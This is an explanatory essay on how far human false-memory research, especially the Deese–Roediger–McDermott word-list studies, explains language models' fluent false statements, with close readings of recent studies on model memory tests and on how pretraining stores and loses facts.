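# Limits of the human false-memory analogy for knowledge stored in language models

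## False memories in people and invented facts in language models

A false memory is a recollection of an event that did not happen, or that happened differently. Psychologists have studied false memories in the laboratory since the 1930s, and can now produce them almost at will in healthy people within minutes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are prone to a similar-looking error, in which they answer a factual question with a fluent, specific statement that is untrue. Some prominent researchers explain this error by comparing it to human false memory, and readers who know the memory research may also expect its findings, such as those about repeated recall, to hold for models. Whether they do depends on how similar the underlying causes of the two errors are.

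A student in a psychology class hears a list of related words, including *bed, rest, awake, tired* and *dream*. A few minutes later, the student sees *sleep* on a printed sheet and marks it as certainly on the list, although it was not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues report asking a state-of-the-art open-source model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it was known. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. They also report that when three popular models were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

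### The word that was not on the list

The student's error comes from a test that James Deese devised in 1959 to predict which extra words people would write down when they tried to recall a list. For each of 36 words, he listed the twelve words that people most often think of in response to it and left out the word itself. The list for *needle* included *thread, pin, eye, sewing, sharp* and *point*. Some lists reliably led people to "recall" the missing word, while others, such as the one for *butterfly*, never did. People tended to falsely recall the missing word when the listed words made them think of it, but it was not enough that the missing word made them think of the listed words. Across the lists, how often the listed words brought the missing word to mind in one group of people correlated at .87 with how often a different group falsely recalled it.

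Hardly anyone followed this up until Roediger and McDermott's *Creating False Memories* (1995) turned it into a method for studying false memory. Psychologists now call the method the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) procedure, and they call the missing word the critical lure.

In their first experiment, 36 undergraduates at Rice University heard Roediger read six lists of twelve words, about one word every second and a half. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down all the words they could remember, and were told not to guess. After the last list, they took a recognition test in which they rated 42 printed words on a four-point scale from "sure" the word was new to "sure" it was old, meaning it had been on a list. Twelve of the words were old. The other thirty were the six critical lures, twelve words weakly linked to the lists (*couch*, for the *chair* list)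 and twelve with no link.

The students recalled 65 per cent of the words they had heard. They also recalled the critical lure after 40 per cent of the lists, about the rate for words from the middle of a list. Random guessing cannot explain this, since they recalled other words they had not heard after only 14 per cent of the lists. On the recognition test, they judged as old 86 per cent of the words they had heard, 84 per cent of the critical lures, 21 per cent of the weakly related words and 2 per cent of the unrelated words. They were "sure" about 75 per cent of the words they had heard and 58 per cent of the lures.

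The second experiment, with thirty students and new lists of fifteen words, went after the experience that accompanied the error. Each student heard sixteen lists from a tape, recalled the words after eight of them and did arithmetic after the other eight. Eight further lists never left the tape box, but words from them appeared on the recognition test as a control. Whenever students judged a word to be old, they also had to say whether they remembered it or merely knew it. "Remember" meant a vivid memory of the word's actual presentation: something about the speaker's voice, the neighbouring word, a thought that had crossed their mind. "Know" meant being sure without any such recollection. False recall rose to 55 per cent of lists, a little above the 47 per cent that students managed for real words in the middle positions. The recognition results of Roediger and McDermott were these:

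| What happened to the list | Real words judged old | Critical lures judged old | Share of those lures "remembered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard, then recalled | 79% | 81% | 72% |
| Heard, then arithmetic | 65% | 72% | 53% |
| Never heard | 11% | 16% | under half |

The figures for critical lures are false-alarm rates, the share of unstudied items that people judge to have been studied. The bottom row shows that words like *sleep* have a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent even when people have not heard the related list. Hearing the list raises the rate to 72 per cent, and trying to recall it as well raises the rate to 81 per cent. The last column surprised the experimenters. In nearly all earlier work with these judgments, people who falsely recognised a word said they knew it, which fits a vague sense of familiarity. Here they mostly said they remembered hearing the word, although it had not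 been presented.

The 40 and 55 per cent figures come from lists chosen because they work, so neither is a general rate of human false memory. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, later tested 36 lists and found large differences in how often they produced the error, although all were designed to produce it. In informal demonstrations, effective lists produced a strong illusion even in graduate students who knew that someone was trying to induce it.

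The cause is less settled. One old idea is that a person who hears *bed* and *rest* thinks of *sleep* at that moment, consciously or not, and later mistakes the thought for something heard. Another gives retrieval a larger role. Students tended to write the lure down late, 63 per cent of the time in the last fifth of their output, so the words they had already recalled may have helped to bring it to mind. In both accounts, the person thinks of the word by association and then mistakes where it came from.

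### Weights, context and parametric knowledge

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, where a piece is a word or part of one. To write an answer, a program picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again. The pick usually involves some chance, so asking for the same person's birthday three times can produce three different dates.

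A model's weights, the numbers set by training, determine how it responds to its input. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), a profile of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, describes the weights as belonging to the connections among artificial neurons, an arrangement that loosely imitates the brain. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

Training starts from random weights and a huge collection of text. Suppose a passage reads "The capital of Norway is Oslo". The model receives the first five words and assigns a probability *p* to "Oslo", the piece that comes next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 3.9 if *p* was 0.02 and about 0.7 if it was 0.5. Training changes the weights to lower the average penalty over the whole collection.

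In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton describes to Mounk one way to find out which direction to change a network's weights. Someone could make a single weight slightly larger, run a few hundred examples through the network, and keep the change if the output has improved on the whole. Hinton's example is a network that recognises birds in photographs, but the same logic applies to words. This method would eventually work, but it would take absurdly long. Engineers instead use backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out the useful direction for all the weights at once. Companies then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which changes the same weights again.

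"Oslo" becomes probable after "The capital of Norway is" because many training passages have each slightly adjusted many of the model's weights. Nobody enters the fact directly. A birthday that appears in one obscure document, or in none, gets little or no such reinforcement. But the model has learned from thousands of other passages that a question about a birthday is answered with a day and a month. It has therefore learned the form of the answer even where it has not learned the date.

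Nor does the result resemble an archive of the training text. The abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which Hinton gave, describes a tiny early model that learned from its errors in predicting the next word. It stored no sentences, and it could still complete sentences correctly, including some that were new to it. (Large models can reproduce passages that recur often in their training data word for word, much as people can recite a prayer. Even then the passage comes out of the weights piece by piece.)

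Besides its weights, a model has its context, the text it can read while answering (the prompt, any documents and the conversation so far). If someone pastes Kalai's curriculum vitae into the prompt and asks for his birthday, a correct answer shows that the model can find a date in a document, but doesn't show what it learned in training. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, with nothing relevant in the prompt. Hinton gave an example on the podcast StarTalk (2026). He had asked GPT-4, when it could not search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. With no hint in the question, it answered that a hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster.

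Here, hallucination means a fluent false statement of fact produced from knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Common usage is broader, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the word to plausible falsehoods of any origin, including those from systems that search for documents before they answer. The narrower definition excludes errors such as misquoting a report in the prompt or accurately repeating a false claim from a retrieved web page. It is more useful here because the comparison with human memory is supposed to be about stored information.

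### The analogy at its strongest

Human memory and language models both reconstruct information. Few psychologists have accepted the popular picture of memory as a recording since Frederic Bartlett distinguished reproductive from reconstructive remembering in 1932. Roediger and McDermott went further, concluding from their word lists that "all remembering is constructive in nature". The memory researcher Ciara Greene told Middlebrooks (2025), in *Ciara Greene on the quirks and complexities of human episodic memory*, that many so-called memory problems are problems with what people expect memory to do, and that errors are a side effect of how it rebuilds the past.

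Hinton applies the same description to chatbots. On StarTalk he said that their errors should be called confabulations rather than hallucinations, and that psychologists have long studied the same thing in people. He said that the brain does not keep memories in files. Events change the strengths of connections, and remembering means using those connections to construct something plausible. When people recall distant events, some of the details will be wrong, and they may be no more confident of the right ones than of the wrong ones. He gave the example of John Dean, who testified under oath about meetings in Nixon's Oval Office without knowing that tapes existed. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later studied the testimony and found that Dean had placed people in meetings they did not attend and attributed statements to the wrong speakers, but had been right about the cover-up as a whole.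 Hinton said that chatbots likewise store neither strings of words nor particular events and make them up when asked, and he concluded that confabulation makes them "much more like people, not less like people".

Errors in both people and models also tend to fit the context. Students who heard *bed* and *rest* falsely recalled *sleep*, and hardly ever an unrelated word. The model asked about Kalai gave possible calendar dates in the requested format. *Knowledge and memory* (Sloan, 2025), which criticizes the analogy, gives a better example. Sloan, a novelist who also programs, asked Claude how to use a library in the programming language Ruby and got three methods in a row that do not exist. He admits that he would have typed exactly the same names if someone had demanded a guess. He thinks most Ruby programmers would have too, because the invented names followed the language's conventions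 so well.

Both the students and the model also answered without hesitation. More than half the time, the students at Rice were sure they had heard a word that nobody had said. The model gave a birthday three times, even though the prompt had allowed it not to answer.

Psychologists were using neural networks to explain human false memory decades before anyone applied the analogy in the other direction. In 1995, Roediger and McDermott listed an artificial neural network among the possible explanations of their result. James McClelland had proposed that remembering reactivates a pattern across many simple connected units. If words related to *sleep* activate much the same pattern as *sleep* itself would, the pattern does not indicate whether the word was ever presented.

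### What the critics say is missing

Sloan asks why he did not guess the method names and then find himself surprised. He answers that he remembers learning the things he knows. He cannot say which afternoon he learned each Ruby method, but each comes with "some tag, some tether", and when he checked for these three, he found no record of having learned them. In his view, a language model has no such record to check. He compares its weights to DNA, which is inherited rather than remembered, and its context to notes that someone finds on waking in a hotel room and does not remember writing.

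The DNA comparison seems too strong, because training does put facts like the capital of Norway into weights, and no genome carries them. Sloan's main point is harder to dismiss, though the DRM results complicate it. The students at Rice had a sense of having learned *sleep* from the list, often with a memory of the voice that said it, and this sense misled them. But on the same test they rejected 80 per cent of the unrelated words with full confidence, compared with only 8 per cent of the critical lures. So people do have a check of the kind Sloan describes, and it fails mainly for things close to what they really learned. Invented Ruby methods that sound like real ones seem to fall into that category, so Sloan may have been a little lucky. The objection is still substantial, because people's check usually works and it is an open question whether models have an equivalent.

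Geoffrey Hinton said in a talk that confabulations are "exactly what people do", and used a mistaken belief of Gary Marcus's as his example. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, replied in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* that similar errors can come from different mechanisms. He is right about the logic. If people and models are alike only in the wrong answers they give, then finding out what makes the human error more frequent, or what cures it, gives no reason to expect the same of a model.

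Writers also disagree about which word to use. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate*, a 2023 blog post, argued for Hinton's term three years before the podcast, but relied on its clinical sense, in which a patient with amnesia invents a plausible story instead of admitting to a gap. Hinton means something that healthy people do all day. Using *confabulation* for both obscures the difference between an amnesic patient's story, which may have no memory behind it, and the account of John Dean, who had been in the room. The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (2024) that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit when they produce false statements, and that all these mental metaphors should be dropped because none helps anyone understand the mistakes. *Hallucination* is at least so well established as a technical label that few readers will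 now take it for a claim about perception.

### Five checks before carrying a finding over

The analogy could be sound for one finding about human memory and useless for the next, so a reader has to examine findings singly. For each one, there are five things to establish about the model:

1. Check whether the study tested the weights or the prompt, because a DRM list pasted into a chat window is part of the context and the model can still read it while answering.
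2. Check whether there was an encoding episode, a single dated event in which the fact was there to be learned, since without one there may be nothing to misremember.
3. Check what the model retains about where the fact came from, which might be an explicit label, a faint trace from which the origin can be partly recovered, or nothing.
4. Check whether producing the fact changes what is stored, as human findings about repeated recall generally assume.
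5. Check what the confidence signal measures, since a firm tone, a high probability for the next word and a good chance of being right are separate quantities.

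## Check whether a study tested the prompt or the weights

The easiest way to give a language model the DRM test is to paste the word lists into a prompt and add some test words below them. The lists are then still available to the model when it answers, as in an open-book exam. The students at Rice could not look back at their lists when they came to *sleep* on the test sheet.

Most current language models are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. For each piece of text, a transformer computes a relevance score for every earlier piece in the context. It then takes a weighted average of information from the earlier pieces, where a piece with score *s* gets a weight proportional to *e* to the power *s*. If *sleep* had been on the list, the earlier *sleep* could get a high score and stand out. Information doesn't fade in this process merely because time has passed,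 although models do sometimes miss things in very long contexts.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families standard tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, with thirty wordings of the instructions. People can repeat about seven digits in order. All six models repeated fifty with 99 or 100 per cent accuracy, and the team never found their limit.

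The models did worse when they had to do something with the text. The larger Llama model could repeat fifteen digits backwards 83 per cent of the time, while the smaller Qwen model never could. Hardly any people can do this. In another task, the models saw a series of symbols and had to say whether each matched the symbol three places earlier. They scored between 67 and 85 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for people.

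A test from the same study requires no memory, because every letter the model needs stays in the prompt. The model sees a short row of letters, such as B B C B B, and must give the response assigned to the middle letter. The smaller Llama model was right 94 per cent of the time when the neighbouring letters had the same response as the middle one, and 47 per cent when they had the other response. Nearby text can therefore cause a wrong answer about a prompt even when nothing has been forgotten, and a model that marks *sleep* as old may be making this kind of error.

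### A DRM test on GPT-4

An earlier draft of the study by de Langis and colleagues, under a different title, also included a DRM test. The published version leaves it out, so the test's result is weak evidence for or against a claim about models.

The revised version of *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) still includes a test that closely follows Roediger and McDermott's second experiment. The team gave a GPT-4 model eight of twelve lists, each with fifteen words, then asked it to label 48 test words as old or new. Half of the test words came from the eight lists. The other half were the critical lures for all twelve lists and twelve ordinary words from the four lists the model had not received.

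The model correctly labelled every word it had been given, but it also labelled 11.4 per cent of the critical lures as old, compared with 5.3 per cent of the other unstudied words. Two smaller open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, also recognised every word they had been given, but they rejected every lure.

In one condition, the model took the recognition test at once, and in the other it solved some simple maths problems first. The students at Rice remembered the real words less well after doing arithmetic than after recalling the list. For a model, however, the maths problems only add text after the list, which stays in the prompt. In the condition without arithmetic, the students had tried to recall the list before the recognition test, but the model had not. The experiment therefore can't show whether trying to recall the list makes a model more likely to accept lures, as it did with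 the students.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether a word's position in the list mattered. People who recall a list freely tend to do best with its first and last words. The model read six lists of twelve words, with a test after each, and recognised the words perfectly at every position. The team reasonably counts this as a difference from people, but the comparison is loose. The human pattern comes from recall and is usually flatter in recognition, as the team acknowledges in the revised paper, and a model with perfect scores can't show any effect of position.

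They conclude that the model resembles people on false memory, describing its responses to lures as consistent with the human effect and even referring to "a high proportion" of lures accepted. They sensibly add that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, but they assume that the behaviour is similar, and the students at Rice had accepted at least 72 per cent of the lures.

### How small the effect is

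Directly comparing 11.4 per cent with 72 per cent could be unfair, because some respondents say "old" more readily than others. Psychologists therefore convert the rates to z-scores. This method assumes that each test word produces some amount of familiarity, and that a respondent says "old" when it exceeds a threshold *c*. It also assumes that familiarity varies from word to word in a bell curve, with an average of *L* for lures and *U* for other unstudied words. Both curves have the same spread, which serves as the unit of measurement.

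The share of lures called old is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *L* − *c*, so converting the percentage to a z-score gives *L* − *c*. The same conversion for the other unstudied words gives *U* − *c*. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the threshold *c* and leaves *L* − *U*, which is how much more familiar the lures were than the other unstudied words.

For the model, 11.4 per cent converts to −1.21 and 5.3 per cent to −1.62, a gap of about 0.4. The students' rates from 1995 give gaps more than four times as large:

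| Who took the test | Lures called old | Other unstudied words called old | z-scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 model, lists in the prompt | 11.4% | 5.3% | −1.21 and −1.62 | 0.4 |
| Students, after arithmetic | 72% | 11% | 0.58 and −1.23 | 1.8 |
| Students, after recalling the list | 81% | 11% | 0.88 and −1.23 | 2.1 |

These figures are rough because they come from group averages and the bell curves are an assumption. A stricter comparison for the students uses lures from lists they had never heard. They called 16 per cent of those lures old, which reduces their gaps to 1.6 and 1.9, still about four times the model's.

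Comparing lures with words that were on the lists weakens the analogy further. The students accepted lures at least as often as words they had heard, so they could not tell the two apart. The model accepted all the listed words and rejected almost nine lures in ten. It accepted a few lures, as people do, but it did not show the illusion that made the DRM procedure famous.

Even the gap of 0.4 is uncertain, because it may come from few trials. One run of the test contains eight lures from lists that the model has read, so the rate from a single run must be a multiple of 12.5 per cent and can't be 11.4. Cao and colleagues do not state how many runs they averaged. If they pooled complete runs, the smallest number that fits is eleven, with ten of 88 lures called old. Eleven runs would also fit the other figure, since seven of 132 ordinary words is 5.3 per cent. With those counts, a difference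 at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the model were no more likely to call a lure old than an ordinary word. The true number of runs may be higher, but the twelve lists contain only twelve lures in total, and more runs would not add new ones.

The perfect record of the two open models is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the paper, these models always gave the same output to the same prompt, so repeating a test adds no information, and their score of zero may be based on as few as eight lures. A model that accepts 11.4 per cent of lures in the long run would still reject all eight about 38 per cent of the time. The result therefore shows that the open models differ from the students, who would almost never have rejected all eight, but not that they differ from GPT-4.

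(The paper explains the repeated outputs by saying that the open models' weights are frozen, meaning that they do not change while the model is in use. But the GPT-4 model's weights did not change during the test either. Identical answers come from a program that always picks the most probable next piece of text.)

The weights do play some part in a test like this. The model learned in training that *bed* is related to *sleep*, which is presumably why the lures attracted more errors than the other words, if they really did. So the test can show how far learned associations interfere with reading. But the model could check whether *sleep* was on the list by looking at the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday, it had nothing to look up, so the rate at which GPT-4 misreads a list can't tell us how often a model will invent a date.

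### Replacing the text with notes

If models avoid human errors because they can reread the text, removing the text should bring some of those errors back. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues came close to testing this in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026). They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people recruited online and to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating digits, judging whether each word in a series had appeared before, and answering questions about a map after studying it for a minute.

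With ordinary instructions, the models were close to perfect on all ten tasks. People remembered an average of 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat twenty. The larger and newer models were no closer to human performance than the others.

Asking the models to behave like people made little difference. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as participants in a psychology experiment, and in a second version of the instructions they added that people have limited memory and make mistakes. On the digit task, the first version made none of the nine models more human-like, and the second helped only a few. Showing GPT-5.4 the complete answers of five real participants helped, but only when the answers came from the same task; examples of people forgetting words did not lead it to forget digits as people do.

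The team had more success with a program that removes the original text. While reading, the model can write notes and keep up to four at a time, each with a short label. The limit reflects a common estimate that human working memory holds about four chunks of information. The program then calls the model again with only the notes and the question.

The team compared the spread of scores among people with the spread among a model's attempts. They put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, plotted the share of each group's scores at or below each point, and subtracted the area between the two curves from 1, so identical curves give a similarity of 1. The notes raised the similarity by up to 0.61 on the digit task, for Qwen3-8B, and by up to 0.26 on the word-recognition task. The gains were less consistent on factual questions about a passage, with 0.29 for Llama 3 8B and none for Claude Opus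 4.6. The rule allows only four notes, and a capable model can perhaps fit most of what matters in a passage into them.

The notes help because they lose information. Once the text is gone, the model has only what it wrote down, so it must either leave out the rest or fill it in with something likely. People are in much the same position if, as Bartlett thought, they reconstruct the past instead of replaying it. Psychologists distinguish verbatim memory, which keeps the exact words, from gist memory, which keeps the general meaning, and a short note tends to keep the gist.

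A DRM list would probably show this well. To save space, a model might reduce *bed, rest, awake, tired* and *dream* to the note "words about going to bed". That note fits *sleep* at least as well as it fits *awake*, so a model relying only on the note could reasonably call *sleep* old. It would still reject *needle*. This would match the human pattern, but it would result from a reasonable guess based on an incomplete record. Wang and colleagues did not include a DRM task, so this prediction still needs testing.

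They tested whether the loss could be useful, since a teaching program might need to predict which text students will remember better. They wrote ten fictional biographies, each in several versions that differed in how hard they were to read or remember, and 100 people answered questions about them with the text out of sight. Given two texts, Llama 3 8B working from notes picked the one people remembered better about 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Without notes, it did no better than guessing. It did best of the models tested, and notes did not help every model.

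A model can reach a human score while making errors that few people would make, and a study that reports only the score will not show this. In the digit task, people's wrong answers had the right number of digits 55 per cent of the time. Models given only the reminder about human memory got the length right in 87 per cent of their wrong answers, often changing one or two digits in the middle. Models working from notes tended to cut the sequence short. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71 per cent of the time for people, 56 per cent for models with the reminder and 94 per cent for models with notes.

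Weights lose information too, so it is quite possible that human-like false memories are rare when a model answers from a prompt and common when it answers from its weights. The experiment with notes makes this more plausible but does not test it. A model reads its notes in the context, as it would read a list. It also wrote them in one pass, whereas training adjusts the weights over a vast number of passages. Wang and colleagues also say that their tasks leave out semantic memory, the human memory for general facts such as the capital of Norway. Semantic memory is the nearest human counterpart to parametric knowledge.

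### What to look for in a methods section

A reader can usually settle the matter by working out what text the model had in front of it when it answered:

| What the researchers did | What the answers depend on |
|---|---|
| Put the material and the question in the same prompt or conversation | How well the model reads its context |
| Let the model search for documents before it answered | The search, and how well the model reads the results |
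| Replaced the material with a summary or notes | What the notes kept, and how the model fills the gaps |
| Trained the model on the material, then asked about it in a new conversation | The weights |
| Asked about a fact from ordinary training, with nothing relevant in the prompt | The weights, though the researchers may not know what the model read |

The third row is easy to overlook. Some chatbots and AI agents summarise the earlier part of a long conversation when the full text no longer fits in the context window, and their later false statements about that part may come from a poor summary.

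The verbs in a paper can mislead readers about whether the model was trained. In the first version of their paper, Cao and colleagues wrote that they "trained the language model to memorize a study list", but they only sent it a prompt. The revised version uses "study", the usual term for human participants, which could mislead just as easily. A methods section that describes real training includes details such as the number of passes through the training text, the size of each adjustment to the weights, or the name of a new version of the model. If the paper mentions only prompts and a company's public interface, the weights almost certainly stayed the same.

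Even in a study of the weights, the prompt needs checking because it can supply part of the answer, for example by naming three of a person's colleagues or offering four possible birthdays. The model should also have no access to web search, and the conversation should be new.

The number of different test items, the number of runs and the error rate on unrelated items are also worth checking. The paper on the DRM test of GPT-4 gives the number of items and the error rate, but not the number of runs. The wording of the instructions can matter as much. De Langis and colleagues found that on their harder tasks a model's accuracy varied considerably across the thirty wordings, while Cao and colleagues chose their prompts partly by asking language models how best to phrase them. A prompt tuned to make a model accurate is likely to produce fewer false memories than a plain one.

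## Check whether there was a learning event to misremember

The students at Rice who marked *sleep* as old were wrong about which words they had heard a few minutes earlier, not about sleep itself. Every answer in a DRM test is a report on an encoding episode, the single dated event in which a person took something in. An answer of "old" is false only if the word was not part of that event.

A model that gives 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday makes a different kind of mistake. The question is when Kalai was born, not whether the date appeared in the model's training text. The answer is false because he was born on another day, and it would still be false if the model had learned the date from a web page that got it wrong.

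In a DRM test, then, "true" and "studied" come to the same thing. For facts about the world they can come apart, which gives four cases:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Training text stated it | Oslo is the capital of Norway | Zorgon-Calidus was the fortieth government of Mars (from an invented passage that researchers added to a model's training text) |
| Training text did not state it | 48,613 + 27,954 = 76,567 | A birthplace for an invented person whose biography researchers kept out of the training text |

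Both false statements count as hallucinations, but they have little else in common. A model that repeats the claim about Mars has learned exactly what it read, like a student who correctly remembers a lecturer's mistake and repeats it in an exam.

The sum is the opposite case, because probably no document states it, but a model can still get it right by working it out. A psychologist who scored the correct answer like a DRM answer would have to call it a false alarm, because the model had never studied it.

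Only the invented person's birthplace is both unstudied and false, as *sleep* was. But the students falsely remembered *sleep* because of a list of words they had heard, and someone could have recorded when they heard the list. Whether anything in training has the same role as that list depends on how facts get into the weights.

### How a fact gets into the weights

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model acquires facts one training step at a time. Each step adjusts the weights once, in this case using 2,048 stretches of text. The team had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented but realistic subjects, including the Martian government, and added them to the training text of OLMo, an open model whose developers release its training text and partly trained versions. In one condition, the same passage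 appeared ten times, once every hundred steps. In another, a paraphrase appeared each time, and in a third, the passage appeared only once. After each step, the team measured the probability the model gave to the words that completed a sentence about the passage, such as a phrase naming the Martian leader.

The probability jumped soon after each exposure and then fell part of the way back. The team measured gains in the natural logarithm of the probability, so ten gains of 0.3 with no losses would add up to 3 and make the words *e*³, or about twenty, times as probable. The model lost its gain quickly at first and then more slowly, losing about as much between 10 and 100 steps after the last exposure as between 100 and 1,000.

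Exact repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two conditions were at a similar level. Chang and colleagues use this to explain why developers get better models when they remove duplicate pages from the training text. The difference in fading was modest, though, and in the most fully trained of the three versions they compared, it disappeared when the test sentence was a paraphrase.

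They also suggest that a fact has to recur in training before the gain from its last appearance has worn off. If the gaps are too long, the probability the model assigns to the fact never builds up, however long training lasts. This is an extrapolation from the rate of forgetting, but it would help explain why models store so little about obscure subjects.

So training contains a great many dated events. But in the ten-passage conditions, the model did not learn about Mars in a single step, and each step that helped was also shaped by about two thousand other texts.

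Models do not learn facts at a steady pace either. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. They tested each person's facts in wordings the model had not seen for that person, so memorising sentences was not enough.

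The models learned in three stages. In a short first stage, they learned which answers were common, such as which cities occur as birthplaces, but not who was born where. If there were 200 equally common cities, a model with only this knowledge would give each one a probability of 1/200, and its penalty, −log *p*, would be 5.3. In the second stage, the penalty stayed near the level expected from this knowledge alone for a long time. The models began to connect names with particular facts only in the third stage. The length of the second stage grew almost in proportion to the number of people to learn about.

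During the flat stage, the models were learning to predict details such as a birthplace from the person's name several words back, and not just from a nearby phrase like "is a native of". When the team gave a fresh model the attention patterns of one that had already passed through the flat stage, the fresh model skipped that stage. They conclude that the finished model does not retain what it was trained on before the flat stage ended. A model can therefore be trained on a biography at a known step and keep no knowledge of the person from it.

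Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people whose biographies they had left out of the training text. The models began to give confident wrong answers about these people at the same time as they began to learn facts about the people in the training text. With 200 cities, a model that puts 90 per cent of its probability on one wrong city leaves about 0.0005 for the right one. Its penalty is then 7.6, which is worse than if it had learned nothing about any individual. The models were less confident about the people left out than about those in the training text, but still more confident than was justified.

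The model learned from data about other people that a name goes with one particular city. It invents a birthplace by applying this pattern to a name that was not in its training data, so it has no episode involving this person to distort.

A model can also lose facts it has learned. When the team then trained their models on new people, the models' knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in only partly prevented this. The effect is similar to retroactive interference in people, where later learning impairs earlier memories.

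*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) shows the same mixture of gain and loss with real text. The researchers trained models on English Wikipedia after linking each mention of a person, place or thing to an identifier, even where the text said only "the team" or "he". They could then look up every step at which a model was trained on a passage that mentioned, say, both the quarterback Josh Allen and the Buffalo Bills. The model they followed kept learning and forgetting facts throughout its training. They count 8 per cent of the rarest facts, with one to ten passages each, as newly learned, and 5.2 per cent of the most common, with more than a thousand, as forgotten.

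How the passages mentioned a fact also seemed to matter. For the most common facts, the model was right more often when a larger share of the passages explicitly named both the subject and the answer. This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues call for experiments that replace pronouns with names to see whether learning improves.

The best simple guide to whether a model knows a fact is still how often the training text mentions it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo about 1,197 facts in twelve languages and, for each fact, counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its object. Across groups of facts with similar counts, the logarithm of the count correlated at .93 with the probability of a correct answer. The count was less informative about individual facts. The best cut-off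 correctly classified between 60 and 84 per cent of them as recalled or unrecalled, depending on the language.

In Catalan, the model gave the right answer for 384 facts that fell below the cut-off, with little or no Catalan text supporting those answers. The team traces such cases mainly to English documents, from which some knowledge carries over, especially when it involves names.

### What counts as a studied item

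A false-alarm rate is meaningful only if the experimenter knows which items were unstudied. This was easy at Rice because the experimenters never played the control lists. It is surprisingly hard to establish which items a language model never saw in training.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found about 150,000 passages in its training text that it could finish word for word. Each passage was fifty tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model had to produce the second half from the first. The team then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text. The new model could still finish about 40 per cent of them.

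When the team searched the training text for a sample of these passages, they found near-copies every time that differed just enough to escape deletion. When they applied a much stricter rule, removing any stretch of text that shared even five tokens in a row with a passage, the new model could finish only about 1 per cent of the passages. Those it could still finish were increasingly patterns that a reader could continue too, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no sign that a model had produced a passage by anything more creative than drawing on near-copies or continuing a pattern.

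They also produced the effect on purpose, by making many versions of a recent post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy and replacing about half of the tokens in each with random ones. No version contained the intact post, but a model with only half a billion weights learned from them to reproduce it word for word.

If a psychologist ran the deletion experiment and defined "studied" as "present word for word in the training text", the new model would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent, even though it had in effect read most of the passages counted as false alarms. Researchers who apply the term to weights therefore need a rule for how similar a text must be to count as the same item. If the rule is too loose, a text counts as studied when the model has only read something with a few words in common, and if it is too strict, ordinary learning counts as false memory. Using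 invented facts reduces this problem because nobody else has written about them.

### Distorting a memory and making one up

Philosophers of memory distinguish errors that distort something a person retained from errors that do not draw on the event at all. In Sarah Robins's version, described in Michaelian's *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (2016), people misremember when they have retained information from the event but their memory is inaccurate, and confabulate when their memory is inaccurate and they have retained nothing from the event. Her example of misremembering is the DRM error. Her example of confabulation comes from experiments in which people come to remember an event that never happened to them, such as getting lost in a shopping mall.

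The Rice results support Robins on the DRM error, because students accepted far more lures related to lists they had heard than to lists they had not.

*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) offers a test for the missing link. A person is confabulating if they would seem to remember the same thing had the past experience been different, even if the apparent memory happens to be true. Bernecker borrows the case of Kent, who has a car accident and then loses all memory of it in a second one. A hypnotist makes Kent believe that he was once in an accident, and by coincidence the details match the first. Kent's belief is correct, but he would have believed the same thing if the first accident had gone differently.

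Michaelian disagrees, because he regards remembering as a form of imagination directed at the past, which can succeed without any information from the event itself. In his view, an apparent memory is a confabulation when the process that produced it is unreliable, meaning that it does not tend to give accurate results. His example is SD, a runner who had suffered a severe head injury. When asked about the previous day, SD said that he had won a race and received a piece of meat, which had been put on his knee. The parts came from SD's real past, including an injury to that knee during a race, but his memory combined them in a way that was unlikely to produce the truth.

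Bernecker replies that reliability itself needs explaining. If someone's memories regularly match past events, something must carry information from those events to the present, and this is the causal link that Michaelian wanted to do without. The reply is persuasive for memories of particular events, but less so where people could reliably work out what must have happened from general knowledge.

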